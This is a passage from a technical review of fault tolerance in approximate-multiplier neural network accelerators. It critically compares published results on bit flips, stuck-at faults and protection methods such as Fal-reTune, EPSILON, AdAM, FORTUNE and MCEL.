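DeepAxe's LeNet-5 is also an odd network for studying masking. It is 85.8% accurate on handwritten digits, whereas the 8-bit LeNet-5 tested by Ahmadilivani and colleagues, who include several of the DeepAxe researchers, is 99.07% accurate. Using 1KVP throughout lowered that network's accuracy by 0.27 points, compared with 10.6 points in DeepAxe. Single faults also do far more damage in DeepAxe's version. Most of its designs lose about 13 points of accuracy on average when an activation bit flips, while in the 2024 study of activation faults, no listed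 layer of an 8-bit LeNet-5 had more than 1.67% critical faults.

A network that makes so many mistakes on an easy task probably places many images close to the border between two classes. Approximation and faults can then each change many answers, so the two kinds of error are more likely to overlap. The trend may be much weaker in a well-trained network.

Repeating the campaign on the 99% network would be a good test. Full approximation with 1KVP would lower its fault-free accuracy by only 0.27 points, so the model predicts that vulnerability would fall by 0.3% of its original value. The images that approximation causes the network to misclassify before any fault is injected could explain little more than that. A large fall would therefore be strong evidence that the multipliers hide faults or widen the gaps between scores.

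The closest existing result is for the seven-layer MLP, which is 98.8% accurate with exact multipliers. Its vulnerability is 1.12 points (46%) lower with 1KVP than with 1KV8, but 0.7 points of that reduction come from lower accuracy without faults. Its accuracy under faults is only 0.42 points higher, well within the worst-case sampling margin of about 1.4 points.

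## Permanent faults in approximate multipliers

Taheri and colleagues flipped one activation bit at a time and found that approximation usually lowered a network's fault vulnerability. In *Exploring Fault-Energy Trade-offs in Approximate DNN Hardware Accelerators* (2021), Siddique, Basu and Hoque reached the opposite conclusion for permanent faults. When they held single bits of the multipliers' outputs at 0 or 1, approximate networks lost far more accuracy than exact ones. Part of the reported gap is accuracy lost to approximation itself, but in the clearest cases most of the gap remains after subtracting that loss.

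*Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) reports that, in gate-level simulations of an accelerator like Google's TPU, accuracy dropped sharply when only four of about 64,000 multiply-and-add units had permanent faults. Factory tests can find such faults, but discarding every chip that has one leaves fewer chips to sell.

### Stuck bits in fully connected networks

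Siddique, Basu and Hoque trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Each dataset has ten classes and 10,000 test images. They trained one version of each network with tanh activations and another with sigmoid. After converting the networks to 8-bit signed integers, they replaced the exact multipliers with approximate ones from the EvoApprox library, without retraining. They then fixed one bit of the product at 0 or 1 in one layer at a time.

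The table shows results for the tanh network on MNIST with a bit stuck at 0 in the first layer. Some figures are derived from the published ones by subtraction. KX2 and KTY are approximate multipliers with mean absolute errors of 0.019% and 0.34%.

| Multiplier | Stuck bit | Fault-free accuracy | Accuracy under the fault | Fault vulnerability | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 7 | 94.81% | 94.19% | 0.62 points | 0.62 points |
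| KTY | 7 | 68.19% | 60.32% | 7.87 points | 34.49 points |
| Exact | 10 | 94.81% | 86.54% | 8.27 points | 8.27 points |
| KX2 | 10 | 94.53% | 85.69% | 8.84 points | 9.12 points |
| KTY | 10 | 68.19% | 16.3% | 51.9 points | 78.5 points |

For bit 7, the paper compares a loss of 34.49 points with KTY to one of 0.62 points with exact multipliers. But KTY's approximation had already caused 26.62 points of the 34.49-point loss, more than three quarters, before any fault. The fault added only 7.87 points.

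The KTY network's lower fault-free accuracy is a much weaker explanation for the result for bit 10. Measured from each network's own fault-free accuracy, the same fault lowered accuracy by 51.9 points with KTY and 8.27 points with exact multipliers. A network that starts at 68% has less accuracy to lose. If the fault had removed the same share of the accuracy above guessing in both networks, the KTY network would have lost only about 5.7 points.

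With KX2, a much finer multiplier, the network lost about half a point more to the fault than with exact arithmetic. The gap was similar for the sigmoid network, which lost 16 points with KX2 and 15.14 with exact multipliers. Approximation therefore doesn't make every network much more fragile, and the large effects come from multipliers that had already seriously degraded the network before the fault.

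The paper's best-known comparison, for the sigmoid network on Fashion-MNIST, is a 66% accuracy loss with KTY against 9% with exact multipliers. It has the same baseline problem as the 34.49 points. The paper measures the KTY loss from the exact network's fault-free accuracy, so the 66% includes the loss from approximation as well as from the fault. If KTY alone lowered this network's accuracy about as much as it lowered the MNIST network's, the fault itself would account for roughly 40 points, still over four times the loss with exact multipliers.

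### Which layers and bits matter

Faults in the first layer did the most harm. In the tanh network with the L1G multiplier, which has a mean absolute error of 0.52%, a stuck-at-1 fault in bit 13 in the first layer lowered accuracy by about 56 percentage points compared with the same network without faults. The same fault in the last layer lowered it by only about 3 points. Siddique, Basu and Hoque explain that an error in the first layer passes through all the others. The first layer of the MNIST network also sums 784 products per neuron, compared with 256 in the later layers, so a recurring error has more chances to accumulate there.

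As expected, faults in higher bits did more damage than faults in lower ones. A stuck lowest bit lowered the accuracy of exact networks by at most about 1 point, but it lowered the accuracy of some approximate networks by up to 9. The larger drop is surprising because a stuck lowest bit changes a product by at most 1, so it can shift a first-layer sum by at most 784 steps, less than a twentieth of the largest single product. If the figure is right, approximation must have left many images extremely close to the border between two classes.

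The paper's accuracy losses of 98% to 100% for faults in the highest bits can't all be right, because the exact MNIST network had only 94.8% accuracy to lose. They are also implausible as relative losses, since accuracy would then be below 2%, far worse than guessing. A drop in accuracy is believable, but these percentages are not a reliable measure of its size.

### One name for two multipliers

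Siddique, Basu and Hoque call their exact multiplier KV8. Taheri and colleagues use the same name for a slightly approximate multiplier with a mean absolute error of 0.0018%. If the first group had used that circuit, its "accurate" baseline would not have been exact.

A change of names in the EvoApprox library probably explains the discrepancy. In one EvoApproxLib list, *Selected circuits*, KV8 has zero error, and KVA and KVB have the errors that Taheri and colleagues give for KV8 and KV9. A second *Selected circuits* list has a match for KVP under the name KR6. The library's code repository, evoapproxlib, also announces a newer version, v2022, which would fit a change between the 2021 and 2023 papers.

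| Name in the 2021 study | Likely name in *DeepAxe* and later work | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| KV8 | KV6 | 0 |
| KVA | KV8 | 0.0018% |
| KVB | KV9 | 0.0064% |
| KX2 | KVA | 0.019% |
| KR6 | KVP | 0.051% |
| L2D | L2L | 0.23% |
| KTY | KXF | 0.34% |
| L1G | L2N | 0.52% |

The mean relative errors also match, except for KTY. It is in neither list, so only one number supports its match. The exact baseline in the 2021 study therefore seems sound.

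In *DeepAxe*, switching from the KV8 multiplier to KV9 nearly halved the vulnerability of a three-layer network. Siddique, Basu and Hoque tested what seem to be the same two circuits, under the names KVA and KVB, and found that they behaved much like exact multipliers, with or without permanent faults. The multipliers alone therefore can't explain why the two groups' results differ.

### From one flipped bit to a stuck output

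The two kinds of experiment differ in where the fault enters the calculation and how long it lasts. With a bit stuck at the multiplier's output, the error develops as follows:

1. The multiplier receives a correct weight and a correct activation, so its inputs contain no error for it to hide.
2. It produces an exact or approximate product.
3. The fault forces one bit of that product to 0 or 1. If the bit already had that value, nothing changes. Otherwise the product changes by the bit's full value.
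4. The accumulator adds the altered product to the running sum.
5. The same happens again with the next pair of numbers, in every layer that uses the faulty hardware and for every image.

Approximation can change which products a permanent fault corrupts, but it cannot shrink the error the fault causes. Take the earlier example of an activation of 100 and a weight of 45, with bit 10 of the product (worth 1,024) stuck at 0. The fault doesn't affect the exact product, 4,500, because that bit is already 0. A multiplier that ignores the three lowest weight bits returns 4,000, where the bit is 1, so the fault reduces the result to 2,976. With a weight of 15, the fault reduces the exact product from 1,500 to 476 but leaves the approximate product at 800.

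A stuck output bit biases a multiplier because the errors it causes all have the same sign. Below the sign bit, a bit stuck at 0 can only make a product smaller, and a bit stuck at 1 can only make it larger. If bit 10 is stuck at 0 in every multiplier in a layer, and the bit should have been 1 in 100 of a neuron's products, the neuron's sum falls by 102,400. A single flip of that bit in one product would have changed the sum by 1,024.

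This may also be why bits stuck at 1 did more harm on average than bits stuck at 0. Blank parts of an image make the exact products zero. A bit stuck at 0 leaves those zeros unchanged, but a bit stuck at 1 turns them all into the same non-zero number.

A stuck bit has the same place value in exact and approximate multipliers, so it does not by itself make an approximate network more vulnerable. The extra damage could come from smaller gaps between the class scores, or from approximation errors that push sums in the same direction as the fault. The fault might also change more of the approximate products, if their bit in that position differs from the stuck value more often. Counting how often each fault changes a product, and measuring the score gaps without faults, would help distinguish these explanations.

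The effect of duration is harder to isolate because the experiments also changed the fault's location. The 34P multiplier reduced critical faults even when weight-input bits stayed stuck for a whole layer, so masking can still work on a lasting fault before the multiplier. A fair test would apply single flips and stuck bits, both before and after the multiplier, to the same trained network.

### Faults inside the multiplier

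Real defects can also occur inside a multiplier, where the remaining logic may mask them. Siddique and Hoque (2023) acknowledge this in *Exposing Reliability Degradation and Mitigation in Approximate DNNs under Permanent Faults*, and inject faults at the multiplier's output to imitate defects that are not masked. This is reasonable for studying severe cases, but it leaves out any difference in how well exact and approximate circuits mask internal defects.

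In *A Reliability Evaluation Flow for Assessing the Impact of Permanent Hardware Faults*, Deligiannis, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2025) injected stuck-at faults into four exact multipliers, two 32-bit and two 8-bit. They fed the circuits random numbers and numbers recorded from LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Some faults had no effect on the product and others caused large errors. Although the faults were permanent, the errors were intermittent because a fault changes the product only for some pairs of inputs. How often errors occurred depended on which network supplied the numbers.

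Applying the same method to approximate multipliers would be useful. A simplified circuit has fewer gates that can fail, which should reduce the number of defects per chip, but a fault in each remaining gate may matter more. Experiments that force the output bit can't measure either effect.

### Convolutional networks on two kinds of hardware

The 2023 study by Siddique and Hoque extends the work to LeNet-5, AlexNet and VGG-11. Its main simulated accelerator is a weight-stationary array of 256 × 256 processing elements, like Google's TPU. In the basic experiment, the researchers held the top bit of the product at a fixed value in a chosen share of the elements. A share of 8% is about 5,200 faulty elements.

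The approximate multiplier in this comparison is L2D, with a mean absolute error of 0.23%. AlexNet classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and the fully connected network classified MNIST digits.

| Network and multiplier | Fault-free accuracy | Accuracy with 8% faulty elements | Fault vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, exact | 82% | 69% | 13 points |
| AlexNet, L2D | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Fully connected, exact | 96% | 52% | 44 points |
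| Fully connected, L2D | 90% | 52% | 38 points |

AlexNet clearly did worse with the approximate multiplier, even after subtracting the 19 points of approximation loss. The fully connected network ended at the same accuracy with either multiplier, so the approximate version was slightly more resilient by the definition of fault vulnerability.

However, the result for the exact fully connected network is doubtful. The paper also reports 76% accuracy for this network with 16% of the elements faulty, which would mean that twice as many faults did less than half the damage. Unless the two experiments used different faults, at least one of the figures is wrong. With 32% of the elements faulty, the accuracy of both exact and approximate networks fell to about 8%, and the choice of multiplier no longer mattered.

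Exact AlexNet kept 69% accuracy with thousands of faulty elements, whereas the 2018 simulations found a sharp drop with four. The errors in the 2018 simulations may have been larger, because the researchers simulated whole multiply-and-add units, and a fault in the adder can affect a number with many more bits than a product. The networks and tasks may also have differed in sensitivity.

Graphics processors divide a matrix multiplication into tiles and compute them in parallel. To test the effect of faults in this design, Siddique and Hoque damaged 40% of one tile at a time. Accuracy fell to between 12% and 40% in the fully connected network and to between 5% and 25% in AlexNet. Damage to smaller shares of a tile had no considerable effect. Accuracy after the 40% damage was generally lower with coarser multipliers, but those multipliers were also less accurate before the damage, so the ranking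 doesn't show how much of the difference came from the faults.

Doubling the width of LeNet-5's layers made little difference. With exact multipliers and 16% of the elements faulty, both versions' accuracy dropped from 97% to between 52% and 54%. Smaller arrays did worse than larger ones with the same share of faulty elements. Siddique and Hoque attribute this to smaller arrays reusing each element more often. But if 16% of the elements are faulty, they compute about 16% of the products at either size, so reuse alone doesn't explain the difference.

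The 2023 paper's headline result is that the same fault causes a 56% accuracy loss in an approximate network and a 4% loss in the exact one. The 56% matches the earlier result for L1G in the first layer, which used the approximate network's own fault-free accuracy as the baseline. Comparing 56% with 4% is fairer than comparing 66% with 9%, and it supports a real increase in vulnerability. However, the body of the 2023 paper mislabels L1G's losses from the two baselines, 82% and 56%, as the losses of the exact and approximate networks, which would make the exact network the more vulnerable one.

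Another discrepancy affects the advice to designers. In 2021, Siddique, Basu and Hoque recommended KRC, a multiplier with a mean absolute error of 0.056%, as a good compromise between energy and resiliency. It kept over 90% accuracy on MNIST and 80% on Fashion-MNIST when the lowest product bit was faulty in the first layer. The 2023 paper gives the same figures for L1G, which has nine times the error and, in the earlier study, scored only about 69% on MNIST even without a fault. The recommendation for KRC is more credible, although a stuck lowest bit is about the mildest fault one could test.

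### Fal-reTune: repairing known faults

If a factory test shows which elements are defective, engineers can adapt the network to that chip. The 2018 study introduced a version of this for exact accelerators, which bypasses the faulty units, sets their weights to zero and retrains the remaining weights to compensate. In a weight-stationary array, bypassing one element can remove many weights, because each element holds a different weight for each tile of each layer.

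Retraining with approximate multipliers is slow because ordinary processors have to simulate them. Siddique and Hoque cite slowdowns of one order of magnitude on a standard processor and three on a graphics processor, and an estimate of 89 days for a network with 50 layers. Their method, Fal-reTune (short for "fault-aware retuning of weights"), avoids this by retraining with exact arithmetic:

1. Find the weights that fall on faulty elements and set them to zero.
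2. Retrain the exact version of the network, resetting those weights to zero after every pass through the training data.
3. Adjust the remaining weights to the approximate multiplier, as in *ALWANN*.
4. Measure the accuracy of the approximate network with the new weights.

For a multiplier M and a weight w, step 3 picks the weight w′ that minimises

Σ |M(a, w′) − a × w|

summed over the possible activations a. Designers can calculate the replacements once for each multiplier and reuse them for every chip. Only steps 1 and 2 depend on where the faults are.

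In simulation, the method restored accuracy to near the exact, fault-free level with up to 50% of the elements faulty. The paper reports 98% for the fully connected network on MNIST and 82% for both AlexNet and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 1 to 6 points lower with 50% faulty elements than with 4%, because so many weights were lost. The MNIST network had scored 96% before the faults, so retraining seems to have improved the network as well as repairing it. Separating the two effects would require giving the fault-free network the same extra training.

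The published results cover only exact multipliers and the two finest approximate ones, KVB and KX2. Siddique and Hoque left out the three coarser multipliers because accuracy in most of the networks was too low even without faults. Permanent faults did the most extra damage with those three, so it remains unclear whether Fal-reTune could make them usable. The method also needs an accurate fault map and a separate round of training for each pattern of defects. If a new fault appears in service, someone must find it and repeat the procedure.

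### EPSILON: looking for faults during use

Khalil and Hoque (2025), in *EPSILON*, describe a method that needs neither a fault map nor retraining after a fault. It uses a multi-exit network, which has extra classifiers at intermediate layers and can stop early when one of them is confident enough. Before deployment, EPSILON records each layer's normal weights in a statistical summary consisting of their mean, standard deviation, quartiles and pattern of zeros. It then handles each image as follows:

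1. Run the network and check the confidence at each exit in turn.
2. If an exit's confidence is above a set threshold, return its answer and stop.
3. If no exit is confident enough, compare each layer's pattern of zeros with the recorded one.
4. If the difference is too large, treat the layer as faulty and replace any weight too far from the mean with the nearest valid value, based on the quartiles.
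5. Run the network again with the corrected weights.

The limit in steps 3 and 4 is (3 + α) standard deviations, where α lies between 0 and 1 and reflects the layer's importance.

Khalil and Hoque injected stuck-at faults into 10%, 30% or 50% of one layer's weights. The table shows VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the KVP multiplier and bits stuck at 1.

| Location of the faults | Unprotected: 10%, 30%, 50% faulty | EPSILON: 10%, 30%, 50% faulty |
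|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 88.12%, 85.05%, 18.84% | 93.83%, 92.75%, 89.72% |
| Second fault point | 88.15%, 85.08%, 85.11% | 91.78%, 89.74%, 88.76% |
| Third fault point | 85.13%, 82.82%, 10.23% | 88.73%, 87.52%, 86.98% |
| First convolutional layer | 77.71%, 35.34%, 10.18% | 85.82%, 39.24%, 25.78% |

EPSILON's twelve results average 80.05%, compared with a published average of 61.23% for the unprotected network. The paper's introduction describes 80.05% as the average at a 50% fault rate, but that figure covers all three fault rates. At 50% alone, the average is 72.8%, and the result for faults in the first layer is only 25.78%. About 70% of the total improvement comes from two of the twelve cases, those with half the weights faulty in the final classifier or at the third fault point.

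The table doesn't give the networks' accuracy without faults, so it can't show how much less vulnerable EPSILON made them. With 10% of the final classifier's weights faulty, the network with EPSILON already scored almost 6 points more, which might partly be because it was more accurate before any faults. In some cases, accuracy was lower with EPSILON than without protection. With the same multiplier and faults in the first layer of WideResNet, another image classifier, accuracy at the three fault rates was 63.24%, 46.32% and 11.12% with EPSILON, and 73.32%, 62.05% and 32.72% without protection.

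Khalil and Hoque also derive an upper limit on the probability of error:

(1 − γ)ᴺ + exp(−α² / 2p)

Here γ is the confidence threshold, N the number of exits and p the fault rate. For γ = 0.7, N = 4, α = 0.7 and p = 0.5, they calculate 0.1855 and conclude that accuracy should be at least 81.45%. But the first term is 0.008 and the second is 0.613, so they add up to 0.62 and the minimum accuracy is 38%. WideResNet's accuracy of 11.12% is below that too, so the formula does not give a dependable lower bound on accuracy.

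Khalil and Hoque report average energy savings of nearly 30% compared with each of the two alternatives tested, largely from stopping early. They measured these savings on a desktop computer that simulated the approximate multipliers, so the results don't show how much energy a chip with real approximate circuits would save.

EPSILON would also miss some of the faults that Siddique and Hoque studied. A bit stuck at a multiplier's output leaves every stored weight correct, so checking the weights would find nothing wrong. A fault that makes the network give a wrong answer with high confidence would not trigger the check, because step 2 would return the answer first. If a memory cell is permanently stuck, writing a corrected weight to it may not change what the hardware reads. The repair would then need spare memory or a replacement value that matches the stuck bit.

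## Designing for efficiency and resiliency together

In most experiments so far, engineers chose a number format or a multiplier to save energy and found out afterwards how it affected the network's vulnerability to faults. Traiola and colleagues recommend planning for efficiency and resiliency from the start, for example by building fault tolerance into approximate circuits. Some methods protect against faults using part of the memory or circuitry that approximation frees, while others train the network to tolerate larger errors.

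### Searching for the best compromises

A chip designer has too many options to test them all. If a network has 50 layers and the chip offers four kinds of multiplier, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to assign multipliers to layers. In *ALWANN*, Mrazek and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of designs and keeps the best ones. One design dominates another if it is no worse on any criterion and better on at least one. The designer then chooses from the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design dominates.

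*ApproxPilot* (2024) speeds up such a search with a neural network that predicts each design's accuracy and hardware cost, which avoids most of the simulation. But recent search methods still take substantial time and evaluate thousands of designs, according to *HAWX* (2026).

*ALWANN* searched for designs with low energy and high accuracy but had no criterion for faults. DeepAxe added fault vulnerability as a criterion, but it is a poor choice. In the earlier invented example with five faults, the approximate design was less accurate than the exact one both with and without faults. Even if the two were equally efficient, the approximate design's lower vulnerability would keep it on the Pareto front. If the search uses accuracy under faults instead, the exact design dominates the approximate one. Fault-free accuracy should remain a separate criterion because most runs have no faults.

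Measuring accuracy under faults makes a search much slower. At DeepAxe's minimum of 600 faults per design, a search through 2,000 designs would run the test set 1.2 million times. The search would also tend to pick designs whose sampled faults happened to do little damage, so the selected designs need a second test with new faults.

### Approximating channel by channel

Layers contain channels that differ in how much error they tolerate. Cherezova, Pappalardo and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Approximation of DNN HW Accelerators based on Channels Vulnerability*, used these differences to choose a separate multiplier for each channel of a 16-bit LeNet-5:

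1. For each neuron, calculate the smallest change in its output that would change the predicted digit.
2. For each channel, find the largest approximation error that exceeds this limit in fewer than 5% of the neurons.
3. Give the channel a multiplier that ignores the corresponding number of low bits in both inputs.
4. In one layer at a time, ignore one more bit in every channel until accuracy falls by a full percentage point, and keep the last setting before that.
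5. Combine the settings for all layers, then back off by one bit in one layer after another until the total loss is below one point.

In the first layer, one channel tolerated an error of only 8 steps under the 5% rule, while two others tolerated 32. Step 5 was necessary because the losses compounded. Each layer's setting alone lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but together they lowered it from 98.87% to 81.09%. Making the setting one bit less aggressive in each of the four layers raised accuracy to 98.03%.

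On an FPGA, the final design used 65% fewer lookup tables than the exact 16-bit design, and less power. Using 8-bit multipliers throughout might have been a simpler way to get much of that saving. The accelerator has 316 multipliers, and an exact 16-bit multiplier takes 416 lookup tables, compared with 81 for an 8-bit one. Switching them all to 8 bits would bring the accelerator to about 51,000 lookup tables, fewer than the 54,640 of the channel-by-channel design. Other studies found that LeNet-5 loses almost no accuracy at 8 bits.

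The researchers also injected no hardware faults. They use "vulnerability" to mean sensitivity to approximation errors, so their experiment shows how to save circuitry but not whether the resulting design tolerates faults.

### AdAM: a multiplier that checks part of its own work

Taheri, Cherezova and colleagues (2024), in *AdAM*, describe an approximate multiplier with built-in fault detection. It extends Mitchell's algorithm, the classic logarithmic multiplier. For 45 × 100, that algorithm works like this:

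1. Find the leading 1 in each input. In 45 (101101) it is in position 5, and in 100 (1100100) it is in position 6.
2. Write each input as a power of two times one plus a fraction: 45 = 2⁵ × 1.40625 and 100 = 2⁶ × 1.5625.
3. Add the positions, 5 + 6 = 11, and separately add the fractions, 0.40625 + 0.5625 = 0.96875.
4. Return 2¹¹ × 1.96875 = 4,032. The exact product is 4,500.

An error in the sum of the positions would at least double or halve the result, so AdAM calculates that sum three times and takes a majority vote. For the fractions, it drops up to two low bits of large inputs and uses the freed part of the adder to calculate the top bits of the sum a second time. If the two results for a bit disagree, the circuit sets that bit to 0.

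Small inputs have short fractions, which leave more of the adder free. In the 8-bit version, AdAM checks two bits of the sum if the larger input is at least 32, three if it is between 16 and 31, and all of them if both inputs are below 16. This suits neural networks because most trained weights are close to zero.

Setting a bit to 0 repairs it only if 0 was the correct value. In the example, the top bit of the fraction sum should be 1. A fault there makes the two results disagree, so AdAM sets the bit to 0 and the product falls by 1,024, as it would without protection. The check therefore stops faults from making a product too large but not from making it too small. It can also cause an error when the fault is in the spare copy and the main result is correct.

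The table compares 8-bit multipliers in a simulated 45-nanometre process. Power multiplied by delay gives the approximate energy per multiplication. The figures for the triplicated multiplier are three times those of the exact one and leave out the voting circuit.

| Multiplier | Area (µm²) | Power (µW) | Delay (ns) | Power × delay (fJ) | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 417 | 360 | 0.85 | 306 | 0 |
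| Exact, triplicated (estimate) | 1,250 | 1,080 | 0.85 | 920 | 0 |
| TOSAM(1,5), approximate | 291 | 231 | 0.88 | 203 | 4.1% |
| AdAM | 152 | 165 | 1.13 | 186 | 4.7% |

AdAM uses 2.74 times less area than the unprotected exact multiplier, and its power × delay is 39% lower. It needs about an eighth of the area that triplication does. However, it is 33% slower than the exact multiplier, and these savings shrink once the rest of the processing element is included. A complete multiply-and-add unit with AdAM is 19% smaller than one with an exact multiplier, and its power × delay is 33% lower.

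To measure reliability, Taheri and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in the multiply-and-add units while running nine 8-bit image classifiers. The table gives the average share of faults that changed the network's confidence by no more than each limit.

| Multiplier | Confidence changed by 5% or less | Confidence changed by 20% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 20.5% | 83.9% |
| Approximate, unprotected | 18.4% | 80.4% |
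| AdAM | 47.8% | 92.2% |
| Exact, triplicated | 100% | 100% |

The researchers describe AdAM's reliability as close to that of triplication. That is fair for the 20% limit but not for the 5% limit, where AdAM's share was only 33% to 57% in eight of the nine networks and 99.6% in the ninth, AlexNet.

The unprotected approximate multiplier did slightly worse than the exact one in eight of the nine networks at each limit, so AdAM's gain comes from its checks and not from approximation by itself. If faults strike in proportion to area, AdAM's smaller area would also give it 64% fewer faults than the exact multiplier, and confidence changes of more than 20% would be almost six times rarer per hour.

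AdAM changed fault-free accuracy by −1.0 to +2.4 percentage points. The largest gain is doubtful because two networks, DenseNet and Inception, have identical figures (92.6% with exact multipliers and 95.0% with AdAM). AdAM also does not protect the accumulator, where Jonckers and colleagues found the most harmful bit flips.

### Range checks on layer outputs

A lower-overhead form of protection checks for values that a layer should never produce. Taheri records the smallest and largest outputs of each layer on ordinary data. During use, two subtractors compare every finished sum with these bounds. Taheri tests three ways to replace a sum outside the bounds: always with the lower bound, always with the upper bound, or with whichever bound matches the sign of the sum.

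The table shows the percentage of critical faults when single bits flip in the activations. For AlexNet, Taheri published results only for the third variant.

| Layer and bit width | Unprotected | Lower bound | Upper bound | Bound chosen by sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, first convolutional, 8 bits | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 |
| LeNet-5, first convolutional, 4 bits | 9.12 | 9.06 | 3.76 | 3.49 |
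| LeNet-5, second fully connected, 8 bits | 1.60 | 1.24 | 1.59 | 0.97 |
| LeNet-5, second fully connected, 4 bits | 25.50 | 13.68 | 19.41 | 5.07 |
| AlexNet, first fully connected, 8 bits | 3.02 | – | – | 0.14 |
| AlexNet, first fully connected, 4 bits | 31.19 | – | – | 8.66 |

Choosing the bound by sign worked at least as well as the other two variants in every LeNet-5 layer at both integer widths. At 8 bits, the upper bound alone helped little, probably because it replaces one large wrong value with another. But in all ten layers, even the best-protected 4-bit network had more critical faults than the unprotected 8-bit network.

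The third variant increased lookup-table use by 8.3% in the 8-bit LeNet-5 and 3.0% in the 4-bit one. The other two variants increased it by about 2% at either width. By comparison, Taheri puts the overhead of full triplication at over 200%.

These results are better than earlier work suggested. Li and colleagues found that faults in an 8-bit classifier caused failures without pushing any activation out of its normal range. Taheri checks the sum before the hardware shortens it to 8 bits, so larger errors are visible. But a quantized network normally clamps that sum to the format's range, which is almost the same as the third variant if the format fits the layer closely. The gain may therefore be smaller on hardware that already clamps its results.

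Redundancy can also take forms other than triplication. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda et al., 2026) describes a satellite accelerator whose two halves can either check each other's results or run separate calculations. In simulated fault injection, checking reduced faulty runs by 96%. While it was on, checking also cut throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%. With checking off, the chip lost 5% of its throughput and 11% of its energy efficiency on a typical convolutional layer. The design needed 15% more area than an unprotected accelerator, including the area for a triplicated controller, a part that range checks do not protect.

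### FORTUNE: using freed memory to protect the top bit

Shortening the weights frees memory that can be used to protect them. FORTUNE, another method in Taheri's thesis, stores two extra copies of each weight's top bit and takes a majority vote whenever the network uses the weight. A 4-bit weight then takes up 6 bits, still a quarter less than an ordinary 8-bit weight.

If each bit flips with probability p, the vote fails only when at least two of the three copies flip, with probability about 3p². At one flip per 10,000 bits, the top bit is wrong about once in 33 million weights instead of once in 10,000. The next bit is still unprotected, but flipping it changes the weight by only half as much.

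The table compares unprotected 8-bit weights with protected 4-bit weights at that flip rate. AlexNet classified pictures of clothing, and the other networks classified CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Network | Fault vulnerability, 8-bit | Fault vulnerability, FORTUNE | Accuracy under faults, 8-bit | Accuracy under faults, FORTUNE | Extra run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 62.40 points | 28.19 points | 30.01% | 63.99% | 42% |
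| ResNet-18 | 14.64 points | 2.63 points | 78.42% | 90.03% | 20% |
| AlexNet | 3.14 points | 0.52 points | 92.18% | 94.39% | 3% |
| Inception | 0.45 points | 0.08 points | 93.25% | 91.95% | 192% |

Three of the networks are clearly more accurate under faults with FORTUNE. Inception is less vulnerable but also less accurate, because going from 8 to 4 bits lowered its accuracy by 1.67 points before any fault. It also takes almost three times as long to run. A search that compared designs only on vulnerability and memory would select the wrong version.

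The thesis's headline figure, an increase in run time of less than 3%, applies only to AlexNet. The measurements come from a graphics processor, and a chip with built-in voting circuits might do better. FORTUNE protects only stored weights, and its voting relies on the three copies failing independently. Since they are in the same memory word, one particle that flips neighbouring bits could corrupt two of them. LEAN also stores its protection inside the weights, but its error-correcting code can repair several flips in one block.

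### Training for a wider margin

A classifier gives the right answer as long as the correct class keeps the highest score, so a larger lead leaves more room for errors. Yayla and Kumar build this into training with MCEL, a modified version of the usual loss function (the number that training tries to minimise). MCEL subtracts a margin m from the correct class's score s before calculating the loss:

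loss = −log[eˢ⁻ᵐ / (eˢ⁻ᵐ + the sum of eᵗ over the scores t of all other classes)]

Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the only other class scores 3. The usual loss treats the network as 88% confident in the right answer, so training has little to correct. With a margin of 4, MCEL subtracts 4 from the correct class's score before computing the confidence, which falls to 12%, so training continues to widen the gap. MCEL also limits scores to between −100 and 100. Otherwise the network could satisfy the margin by enlarging every score, which would also enlarge the errors from faults.

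Yayla and Kumar tested four image classifiers with 2-, 4- and 8-bit weights, and two with binary weights, by flipping random bits in the stored weights. In the example they highlight, with 1% of the bits flipped, a 4-bit network for classifying pictures of clothing was 15.32 percentage points more accurate when trained with MCEL than with the usual loss. MCEL made the top class's lead over the next class about 20 times larger in that network, but only about three times larger in the networks for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs. Those two networks also tolerated fewer faults.

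MCEL needs no extra hardware and no fault injection during training. However, it helped less at 8 bits than at 2 or 4, and the published comparison uses the best margin for each network. For networks with more than one bit per weight, Yayla and Kumar compare MCEL only with the usual loss, so it is unclear whether MCEL beats training with injected faults. They expect wider margins to help with approximate circuits too, but they did not test any approximate multipliers.

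### A network that repairs its own weights

A network that predicts a quantity, such as a house price, has no classes and therefore no margin to widen. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, designed a method for such networks. During training, a penalty pushes each row of weights towards a pattern that a sum of 32 fixed cosine waves can reproduce almost exactly. A badly corrupted weight then stands out from the pattern, and the software repairs it as follows:

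1. Fit the 32 waves to the row of weights.
2. Measure how far each weight is from the fit, relative to the largest weight in the row.
3. If one weight stands out enough, fit the waves again with the suspect weights set to zero.
4. Replace the suspect weights with the values from the second fit.

The software applies the same repair to each layer's results before the activation function. It can recalculate the waves at any time, so it needs no spare copy of the weights and, unlike Fal-reTune, no map of the faults.

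Ma and Bloom tested six small networks with 18,000 to 70,000 parameters on tasks such as predicting the remaining life of a jet engine. They simulated particle strikes on 8-bit weights, and a third of the strikes flipped two or more neighbouring bits. They measured how many bits could flip before the prediction error rose by a given amount, and compared the result with that of an unprotected network.

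| Rise in prediction error | Error-correcting code | Self-healing network |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.62 times as many flips | 2.04 times as many flips |
| 10% | 1.43 times | 2.06 times |
| 50% | 1.07 times | 1.96 times |

The code can correct only one flipped bit per memory word, so it fails when damage accumulates or several neighbouring bits flip together. It did better than the self-healing network at low damage, and also at the 5% threshold when only a tenth of the strikes flipped several bits. Limiting the range of activations, which worked well in Taheri's classifiers, had almost no effect in these networks.

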